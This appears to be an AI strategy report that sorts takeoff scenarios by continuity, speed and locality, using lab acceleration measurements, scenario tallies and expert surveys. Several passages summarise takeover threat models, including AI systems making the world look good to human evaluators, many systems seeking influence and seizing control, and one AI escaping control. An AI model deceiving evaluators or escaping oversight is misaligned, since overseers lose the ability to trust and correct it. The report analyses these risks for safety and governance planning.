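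A jump seems most likely on these judgment tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, ten years of progress at the current rate would be thirty doublings, or a billionfold increase in task length, so almost nothing could count as a jump. Where AI has barely improved, a much smaller gain could equal ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If judgment is the main thing AI researchers lack, the combined indices could rise smoothly until a discontinuous takeoff begins.

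Looking only at released models can also make smooth progress seem jumpy. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress could appear to jump once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continue at the same pace if only its public models are counted. When the company's unreleased models are included, the data show a continuing acceleration.

### Speed: how much research AI does, and how much faster research goes

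Nobody can measure the length of a takeoff in advance. The closest available measurements are of how much AI research is automated and how much that automation speeds up the research. These are different quantities, but people often treat them as the same, which makes the leading labs' reports seem to conflict.

Anthropic's figure of 26 percent was up from under 1 percent in February. It relies on ratings by the company's own models, and humans still supervised the work. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's account of the report, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits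 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities.

These findings can all be true at once. Even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If 12 percent of code changes need no human, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.14 times for coding, and less for research as a whole. A lab would have trouble detecting such a small speed-up in its rate of progress.

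AI can also be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. Suppose each year's improvements take 1.3 times as much research as the last year's, and AI makes researchers 1.3 times as productive. Progress then continues at the old rate, but it would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu may have meant something like this, or AI may have started to help more after the October report. An interview is also much less precise evidence than a measurement.

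The labs may also differ from one another. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in spring 2026, says that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools. At the time, Anthropic's engineers were already using Mythos, which the company offered to outsiders only for cybersecurity.

The best outside measurement of the speed-up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

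METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches the figure that led the AI 2027 group to move its forecasts earlier.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Another likely reason, based on Epoch's public scores, is that Anthropic was catching up. From September 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose about 1.7 times as fast as in the previous 19 months, while the best score from any lab rose only about 1.2 times as fast. This comparison depends on a few noisy scores, but it suggests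 that Anthropic's acceleration overstates the field's.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. The company's policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR got 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The difference between 1.9 and 2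 hardly matters for judging a takeoff, because the uncertainty is much larger.

More importantly, these figures mostly come from well-specified tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from index scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

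Measures of how much AI helps individual workers have the opposite problem, because they can exaggerate the effect on research. In a survey by METR (2026), people said AI tools made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew people had overestimated such gains before.

Code output can be even more misleading. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that the gain in research can be far smaller. If half of a project's time goes to work other than coding, and AI can't speed up that half, then even instant coding can at most double the project's pace. Beyond that, the extra code mostly goes into ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before.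 Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but a 45-fold increase in code alongside a roughly twofold increase in the rate of progress is what one would expect if something other than coding is now the main constraint.

None of these measurements shows how long a takeoff would last. The share of research that Claude leads would reach 100 percent in early 2028 if it keeps rising in a straight line, or pass 95 percent in spring 2027 if it follows an S-shaped curve like the one for test scores. These projections estimate when a takeoff might start, and it could then last six months or six years. METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but Globaia notes that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Twelve months is also too short to rule out a slow takeoff, which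 could stall in its second or third year.

### Locality: the gaps between labs

One way to estimate a lab's lag is to find when the record first reached the lab's current score. The table shows lags estimated this way from Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026.

| Developer | Best model so far | Score | Lag behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | Holds the record |
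| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | Held the record until June |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | About 4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 | About 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 | About 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | About 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 | About 6 months |

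Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, which is about two months of progress, so the order of the followers is not very reliable. Google's entry is from its smaller Flash line because its Gemini 4 models came later.

Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed close since then. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, a gap of about seven weeks at the current rate of progress. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Coding is probably more useful than mathematics for automating AI research, so the lab with the higher overall score may not be the one whose AI speeds up research most.

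Open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run, are not far behind either. On December 3, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An average over many tests can therefore hide a longer lead in an ability that matters greatly for power.

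The gap may also be wider in practice than on tests. Second Thoughts put it at about eight months in spring, reasoning that Chinese models tended to do better on tests than in real use. It also argued that Chinese developers rely on American models to generate training data and to see which methods are worth pursuing. In that case, the gap might grow quickly if American developers stopped releasing their best models.

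Anthropic and OpenAI may be close to withholding their best models from the public. Axios reported in November that both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If a leading lab keeps each model to itself for four months while its rivals release theirs immediately, a public lead of three months is a true lead of seven. If the rivals also wait four months, the true lead is still three. So unreleased models probably make the two labs' lead over open-weight developers larger than it looks, but they don't necessarily change the gap between the two labs.

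An announcement on December 5 supports this. Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That would be quite a coincidence if one company were far ahead. But the announcement concerns only one kind of ability, and the companies are withholding their methods. One company might have made its discovery months before the other, or with much more help from human mathematicians.

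Locality depends on chips as well as model quality, and companies rank differently on the two. Second Thoughts describes Google as having almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, although Google's models were behind. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for about twice as much future data center capacity as Anthropic, and describes Chinese labs as severely short of chips. Because model quality and chips are distributed so differently, no company seems close to having more AI capability than all others combined.

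### Which combinations these measurements fit

The measurements fit smooth, global takeoffs best but don't settle the speed. No published index shows anything close to a jump of ten years' progress, and at least two labs are near the frontier. A smooth, fast, local takeoff is still possible, because even a lead of a few weeks could become decisive if it held while doubling times shrank. The measurements do least to rule out the jumpy combinations, because they capture little of the research judgment that AI systems still lack.

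The most informative evidence about continuity would be a sudden increase in how useful METR's staff find the evaluations that models produce. If they found none of one model's evaluations useful and then preferred its immediate successor's evaluations to their own, a jumpy takeoff would become much more plausible, especially if the gain came from a new method that other labs didn't have.

The main indicator of takeoff speed to watch is whether Anthropic's acceleration continues. If software efficiency doubles every nine months without much help from AI, a thousandfold gain within two years requires research to go almost four times as fast on average. METR's estimate of the speedup is about half that. A repeat assessment in late 2027 that found a factor of four or more, or a finding by Google DeepMind that its own research had clearly accelerated, would be evidence for a fast takeoff. A slow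 takeoff would look more likely if AI led most of the research at these labs but progress were still only about twice as fast as before.

A local takeoff would become more likely if the gap between the two leading labs, counting their unreleased models, grew to six months, or if one of them acquired most of the world's new chips. Outsiders can't currently measure that gap, but knowing when Anthropic and OpenAI each found the cryptographic weaknesses would be a useful start.

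## Which combinations published scenarios and surveys neglect

Published takeoff scenarios tend to be either fast and local or slow and global. Of the sixteen sorted below, thirteen fit one of these two patterns, and none clearly describes a jump followed by a slow takeoff. Analysts may have considered the missing combinations and found them unlikely, but many analysts use classifications that can't represent some combinations, so they would have no reason to notice a gap.

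### What the main classifications leave out

A 2021 comparison of seven AI takeover stories sorts them by speed, by whether one AI system or many take over, and by the systems' goals. It counts a takeoff as fast if capabilities jump suddenly, well beyond what past progress would suggest, so it combines continuity and speed on one axis. *AI 2027* would count as slow because it follows an accelerating trend, even though it finishes in about a year. The seven stories fill all four combinations of speed and number of systems, so the comparison seems complete, but treating continuity and speed separately would give eight combinations.

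*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, comes closer to covering all eight combinations. It treats a jump, an intelligence explosion, the speed of economic growth and the spread of capability among many systems as four separate outcomes. But it measures speed by how fast the economy grows once the technology has matured, so it is unclear how to classify a takeoff that one lab completes before the economy reacts. It also assumes that one project leads right after a jump, which allows rivals to catch up later but excludes a breakthrough that a university publishes immediately.

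The project also summarizes four well-known positions on takeoff. Yudkowsky's is the only one with a jump, and also the only one in which capability ends up concentrated. The underlying model allows either to happen without the other, though a reader of the summaries could easily conclude that concentration requires a jump. Smooth progress could still leave only a few projects if building advanced AI has high fixed costs, and an intelligence explosion could speed up every project equally.

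Issa Rice's table on Issawiki adds Kokotajlo's smooth but local takeoff. However, Rice defines a discontinuity as requiring one project to pull ahead, so a leap that many projects share doesn't count. The table also has no column for calendar time. Rice mentions it as a possible axis but doubts that the real disagreement is about it.

*Paths to singleton* (Hoffman, 2016) draws a tree of possible takeoffs. It first separates smooth progress from a sudden gain in resources by one project, such as an insight, money or hardware. Either branch can lead to a singleton, a single agent that controls everything, or to a lasting division of power. Hoffman argues that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters, because the first singleton would suppress any later one. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in the comments that slower paths matter if nobody takes the fastest one or if someone blocks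 it. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to study slow, local takeoffs even if a fast one is possible.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, can express all eight combinations because it separates speed, continuity and polarity (its word for locality). It points out that a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one discontinuous, and it adds a fourth factor, how similar the AI systems are to one another. Its definition of speed is less clear, because it also describes slow takeoffs as linear or exponential and fast ones as faster than exponential. An emulation economy that doubles every month at a steady rate would count as slow under that description because its growth is exponential, even though it would be fast in calendar time.

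*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios on two axes: fast or gradual, and centralized or decentralized. "Gradual" here means that progress levels off and AI settles into narrower uses. This is closer to no takeoff than to a slow one, so the axes leave out a takeoff that takes ten years to complete. CFG also considered "discontinuous take-off" as a factor, but defined it by speed rather than continuity, as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of its core factors because it seemed to mostly affect the chance of misalignment.

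| Classification | Continuity | Calendar speed | Locality | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven takeover stories (2021) | Merged with speed | Merged with continuity | Number of AI systems | Smooth and fast; jumpy and slow |
| *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* | Yes | Economic growth instead | Yes | A jump that many projects share from the start |
| Issawiki | Merged with locality | No | Yes | Jumpy and global; any difference between fast and slow |
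| Hoffman | One project's sudden gain | No | A single controller or several | A shared jump; any difference between fast and slow |
| CeSIA | Yes | Yes, though partly by the shape of the curve | Yes | Nothing |
| CFG | No | Fast or leveling off | Yes | Slow takeoffs; any difference between smooth and jumpy |

Newer work hasn't settled on better terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, still describes slow takeoff as continuous and fast takeoff as discontinuous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats polarity and linearity as separate dimensions, and sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. But it classifies catastrophes, including cyberattacks and environmental damage, rather than takeoffs.

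### Sixteen scenarios in eight combinations

The next table sorts scenarios by what happens during the takeoff, based on their dates and descriptions rather than on authors' labels such as "slow". If a scenario leaves one dimension open, it appears as a doubtful case under the combination that best fits the rest of the story, with the alternative in brackets. A story with several endings counts once. Scenarios that never reach the end of a takeoff, such as CFG's Plateau, don't count.

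| Combination | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, fast, local | *AI 2027*; the rapid scenario of Davidson and colleagues | Shulman's emulation project (jumpy, fast, local) |
| Smooth, fast, global | Hanson's emulation economy | None |
| Smooth, slow, local | None | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff (smooth, fast, local) |
| Smooth, slow, global | Christiano's two stories from 2019; Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*; the gradual and bumpy scenarios of Davidson and colleagues | Critch's Production Web (jumpy, slow, global); Drexler's AI services (smooth, fast, global); Christiano's "slow" takeoff (smooth, fast, global) |
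| Jumpy, fast, local | Yudkowsky's "foom"; Byrnes's brain-like AI | None |
| Jumpy, fast, global | None | Critch's Flash Economy (smooth, fast, global) |
| Jumpy, slow, local | None | None |
| Jumpy, slow, global | None | None |

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems learn to make the world look good to human evaluators, while people patch each failure as it appears. The bumpy scenario counts as slow because, according to Davidson and colleagues, significantly superhuman AI arrives in it only after long delays and industrial expansion. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is a doubtful case of a slow one, because AI's research ability could go through the whole takeoff in less than two years while the world economy, which Christiano's test measures, was still speeding up.

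Half of the sixteen scenarios are smooth, slow and global, but these eight come from only four authors or teams, and Christiano wrote four of them. Speed and locality are closely linked in the sample. Five of the seven fast scenarios are local, and eight of the nine slow ones are global. Only three scenarios contain a jump.

Moving all six doubtful cases to their alternative types changes some of these counts a lot. The number of smooth, fast, global scenarios rises from one to four, while the smooth, slow, local type and the jumpy, fast, global type both drop to zero. The jumpy, slow, global type gains one scenario, and the jumpy, slow, local type has none either way. So analysts may have described more smooth, fast, global takeoffs than it first appears, but if so, they usually called them slow.

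These counts show how often each combination appears in this sample, not how likely it is. Most of the authors belong to a small, English-speaking community whose members read and respond to each other's work, so two similar scenarios may come from one idea rather than two independent judgments.

### What the expert surveys measured

Surveys could correct for scenario writers' tendency to choose what interests them, but the two most relevant surveys didn't cover combinations. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to judge how likely each of several routes was to have led to it.

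| Route to catastrophe | Average weight | Closest combination |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over | 16% | Jumpy, fast, local |
| Many AI systems seek influence and eventually take control (Christiano's second story) | 16% | Smooth, slow, global |
| AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose control (Christiano's first story) | 18% | Smooth, slow, global |
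| War or misuse | 26% | None in particular |
| Other | 25% | Unknown |

The weights add up to 101 because of rounding. The three routes that describe a takeoff cover only two of the eight combinations, the two most familiar. Anyone who expected a smooth, fast takeoff inside one lab had to choose the nearest story or "other". At least a few of the answers under "other" described variations on the three takeoff routes.

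The weights depend on both how likely and how dangerous each kind of takeoff is, so they are also not forecasts of how a takeoff will go. Suppose that smooth, slow, global takeoffs are six times as likely as jumpy, fast, local ones, but only a third as likely to end in catastrophe. They would then cause twice as many catastrophes, roughly the ratio the respondents expected. The ratio would be the same if both kinds were equally dangerous and the smooth, slow, global kind were twice as likely.

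The choice of sample is a further limitation. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that earlier surveys of AI experts probably lost respondents who found the subject silly. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett largely avoided that problem by surveying people who already worked on AI risk, but many of those people presumably chose the field because particular scenarios had convinced them.

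For *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey recruited more widely, from universities, companies, conferences and online forums, though they acknowledge a strong Western bias. They used morphological analysis, the method behind the pairwise checks earlier in this report, with 14 dimensions and more than 15 million possible combinations. Seventy-nine people rated how likely each value of each dimension was, and 42 rated how large its impact would be.

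| Condition | Likelihood (out of 100) | Impact (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 88 |
| Moderate takeoff, uncontrolled | 55 | 60 |
| Moderate takeoff, competitive | 55 | 50 |
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |
| Centralized: one lab or government program | 38 | 75 |
| Multipolar: leading companies in several countries | 66 | 56 |
| Decentralized: widely available to the public | 49 | 40 |

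These likelihoods are ratings and don't add up to 100 within a dimension. The takeoff scale also mixes continuity with speed. According to the document *Definitions for Conditions*, both kinds of moderate takeoff last from many months to less than a decade and contain no sharp discontinuity. Yet the same definitions mention surprising or unexpected capability jumps. A respondent who expected a large leap followed by eight years of building factories would have had trouble choosing an answer.

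A bigger problem is that Kilian and colleagues score a pair of conditions by averaging the scores of its two members. On the published averages, fast and multipolar gets 55.5, fast and centralized 41.5, and slow and multipolar 49.5. The high score for fast and multipolar only reflects the high rating for "multipolar", so it isn't evidence that experts expect fast, global takeoffs. The averages could be the same even if every respondent thought that a fast takeoff would always be centralized. The researchers removed logically inconsistent pairs, but that doesn't show which of the remaining pairs tend to occur together.

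To learn this, a survey would have to ask conditional questions, such as how likely one project is to end up ahead of all others if the takeoff lasts less than two years, or ask respondents to divide 100 points among the eight combinations. Neither survey did so, and there is therefore no good estimate of what experts think about the combinations that scenario writers neglect.

### Why the gaps exist

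Fast, global scenarios are scarce partly because of an assumption that speed determines locality. *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff multipolar*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this assumption. Its author had believed for years in a fast takeoff "and therefore a unipolar world", and after being half persuaded of a slow, multipolar takeoff, had much less idea what to do about it. The post changes both dimensions at once without considering a takeoff that is fast and global. Speed favors a single winner only if rivals can't copy the leader in time, so this gap comes more from vocabulary that merges speed with locality than from evidence that the combination is improbable.

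*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues more broadly that most plausible scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soon lean heavily toward centralization, either because labs work closely with a government or because one AI escapes control. This seems wrong for takeoff scenarios in general, since global ones outnumber local ones by ten to six in the tally, but it fits the fast scenarios much better. The author works for the Foresight Institute, which has a stake in the argument because it funds decentralized AI projects. But the post admits that there are few coherent visions of a good multipolar future and asks readers to suggest more, which is consistent with a real gap.

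Davidson and colleagues say that analysts have paid too little attention to intelligence explosions that need better or more chips. They add that there has been relatively little strategic thinking about their gradual and bumpy scenarios. Both scenarios are smooth, slow and global, the combination with the most stories in the tally. But the other stories with this combination are mostly about AI services, automated companies and people losing control. They contain much less about who would own the chip factories, power plants and mines that determine the pace.

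*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) already split rapid takeoffs into those driven by abundant hardware, faster hardware and smarter software. Davidson and colleagues mainly complain that too little work has gone into what governments should do about the hardware routes, which is much harder than listing them. Improbability doesn't justify this gap, because their rough estimates leave about a 40 percent chance that progress accelerates only with the help of hardware, if regulation and war don't interfere.

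Interest in the worst cases explains more of this gap. A software explosion would come first and leave the least time to respond, so it is sensible to study it first. In the ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected, fast takeoff and centralized control have the highest impact scores in the table, although respondents rated both below 50 for likelihood. Someone who wants to prevent the worst outcome could reasonably work mostly on a scenario they don't expect, so the amount of work on a scenario doesn't show that it is likely.

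CFG is unusually open about selecting scenarios this way. Its researchers started with nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations, then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought cases of misuse would be more useful to policymakers, not because they considered such futures unlikely. CFG declined to assign probabilities to the scenarios it kept. This is a defensible way to design an exercise, but the scenarios it omits are not evidence about what will happen.

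Some omissions look like oversights. CFG ruled out a world with no international agreement in which one developer has a clear lead of at least a year and the United States has only a narrow lead over China, reasoning that these two conditions couldn't both be true. But CFG counts the American lead as narrow whenever the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, even if the American developer is behind. Taken literally, the definitions allow both conditions to be true when a Chinese developer has the clear lead. CFG therefore excluded a local takeoff in China because of how it worded two definitions, though it might also have found that scenario implausible.

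Smooth, slow, local takeoffs are rare in the tally for a better reason. Few leads last for years, though heavy reinvestment in chips or a government merger could sustain one that long. Hoffman's focus on the fastest path to a singleton also draws attention away from this combination. Because it is improbable, it deserves less attention than fast, local takeoffs, but probably more than it gets.

Improbability is by itself a good explanation for the neglect of discontinuous, slow, local takeoffs, which depend on someone keeping a secret for years. It explains the neglect of the global version less well, because that version doesn't require such secrecy. Vocabulary probably matters more there, since a jump followed by ten slow years sounds like a contradiction if "fast" means "discontinuous". The scenario also lacks a villain and a sudden ending, which may be why nobody has written it.

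### How preparation would change

Hoffman suggests that if one AI gains control, its values may be the only thing that matters, whereas a multipolar outcome also requires institutions that give AI systems and people reasons to cooperate. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that the technical problems differ so much, because a method that makes several superintelligent systems cooperate with people could probably also control one. Taylor sees efficiency as the main difference. A project with a large lead can use safety methods that make its AI slower or more expensive, while projects in close competition need methods that have little effect on speed or expense.

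Hoffman agrees about efficiency but gives an example in which a solution wouldn't transfer. Suppose a few large firms rent out many weak AI assistants, and each firm could gain a lot by turning its computers into one powerful system. If one tried, its rivals' assistants might detect and stop it. That protection disappears if there is only one firm. Preparing for a global takeoff therefore means making sure projects can watch one another, as well as making each project's AI safe.

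**Fast and global.** Many projects would have dangerous AI within months, so governments would need to agree before the takeoff begins on which systems companies may release, who can order a shutdown and how to check compliance. CeSIA notes that if most of the systems share a design, a safety method that works for one may work for the rest, but a flaw could affect them all at once. More varied designs raise the chance that at least one system is trustworthy, but also that at least one is dangerous. If the takeoff begins with a jump, the decision whether to publish the breakthrough becomes critical, because nobody can recall a method once thousands of groups have it.

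**Smooth, slow and local.** CFG points out that a large lead could give a developer more time to work on safety and governments an easier chance to intervene. A leader that feels secure also has less reason to cut corners than one with a rival three weeks behind. The greater risk is that the leader becomes too powerful for anyone to restrain. Governments would need to track each project's share of the world's chips and impose conditions while they can still enforce them. Competition law matters much more here than in a takeoff too fast for courts to act.

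**Jumpy, slow and global.** When progress is smooth, developers can test safety measures on weaker AI and be fairly confident that the measures will work on the next generation. A leap to a new kind of AI as capable as human researchers could invalidate much of that work at once. But if further progress takes ten years, researchers would have time to start again. The most valuable preparation would be the ability to delay deployment for the first few months and move safety researchers quickly to the new method. Later, governments could use the shortage of chips and factories to control the pace.

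In a **jumpy, slow and local** takeoff, outsiders would first have to find out that the leap had happened, and the leader would have strong reasons to hide it. Once they knew, they would still have years to act. Inspectors inside labs and legal protection for whistleblowers would therefore help more than international negotiations about a discovery that other countries don't know exists. These measures are also useful in a fast, local takeoff, so governments can justify them without believing that this combination is likely.

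**Hardware-driven takeoffs.** Different countries would matter in a smooth, slow, global takeoff that depends on industry. Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to play a larger part than in a software explosion, because they can expand industry quickly and may regulate it less. Authoritarian governments in general might have an advantage for the same reason. Policies that concentrate on a few American labs would then miss many of the owners of factories, mines and power plants. To keep their influence, democracies might need to make it easier to build these at home, which is quite different from most current AI safety proposals.

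Planners can test some policies against more than one combination with fairly little work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, starts from an AI Futures Project example in which an unrestrained takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper repeats its main results for a takeoff of 36 months, which is long enough to count as slow rather than fast. Changing continuity or locality would take more than changing a number in the model. After a jump, past growth in computing power could be a poor guide to what AI can do, and a local takeoff might leave only one project whose compliance mattered.
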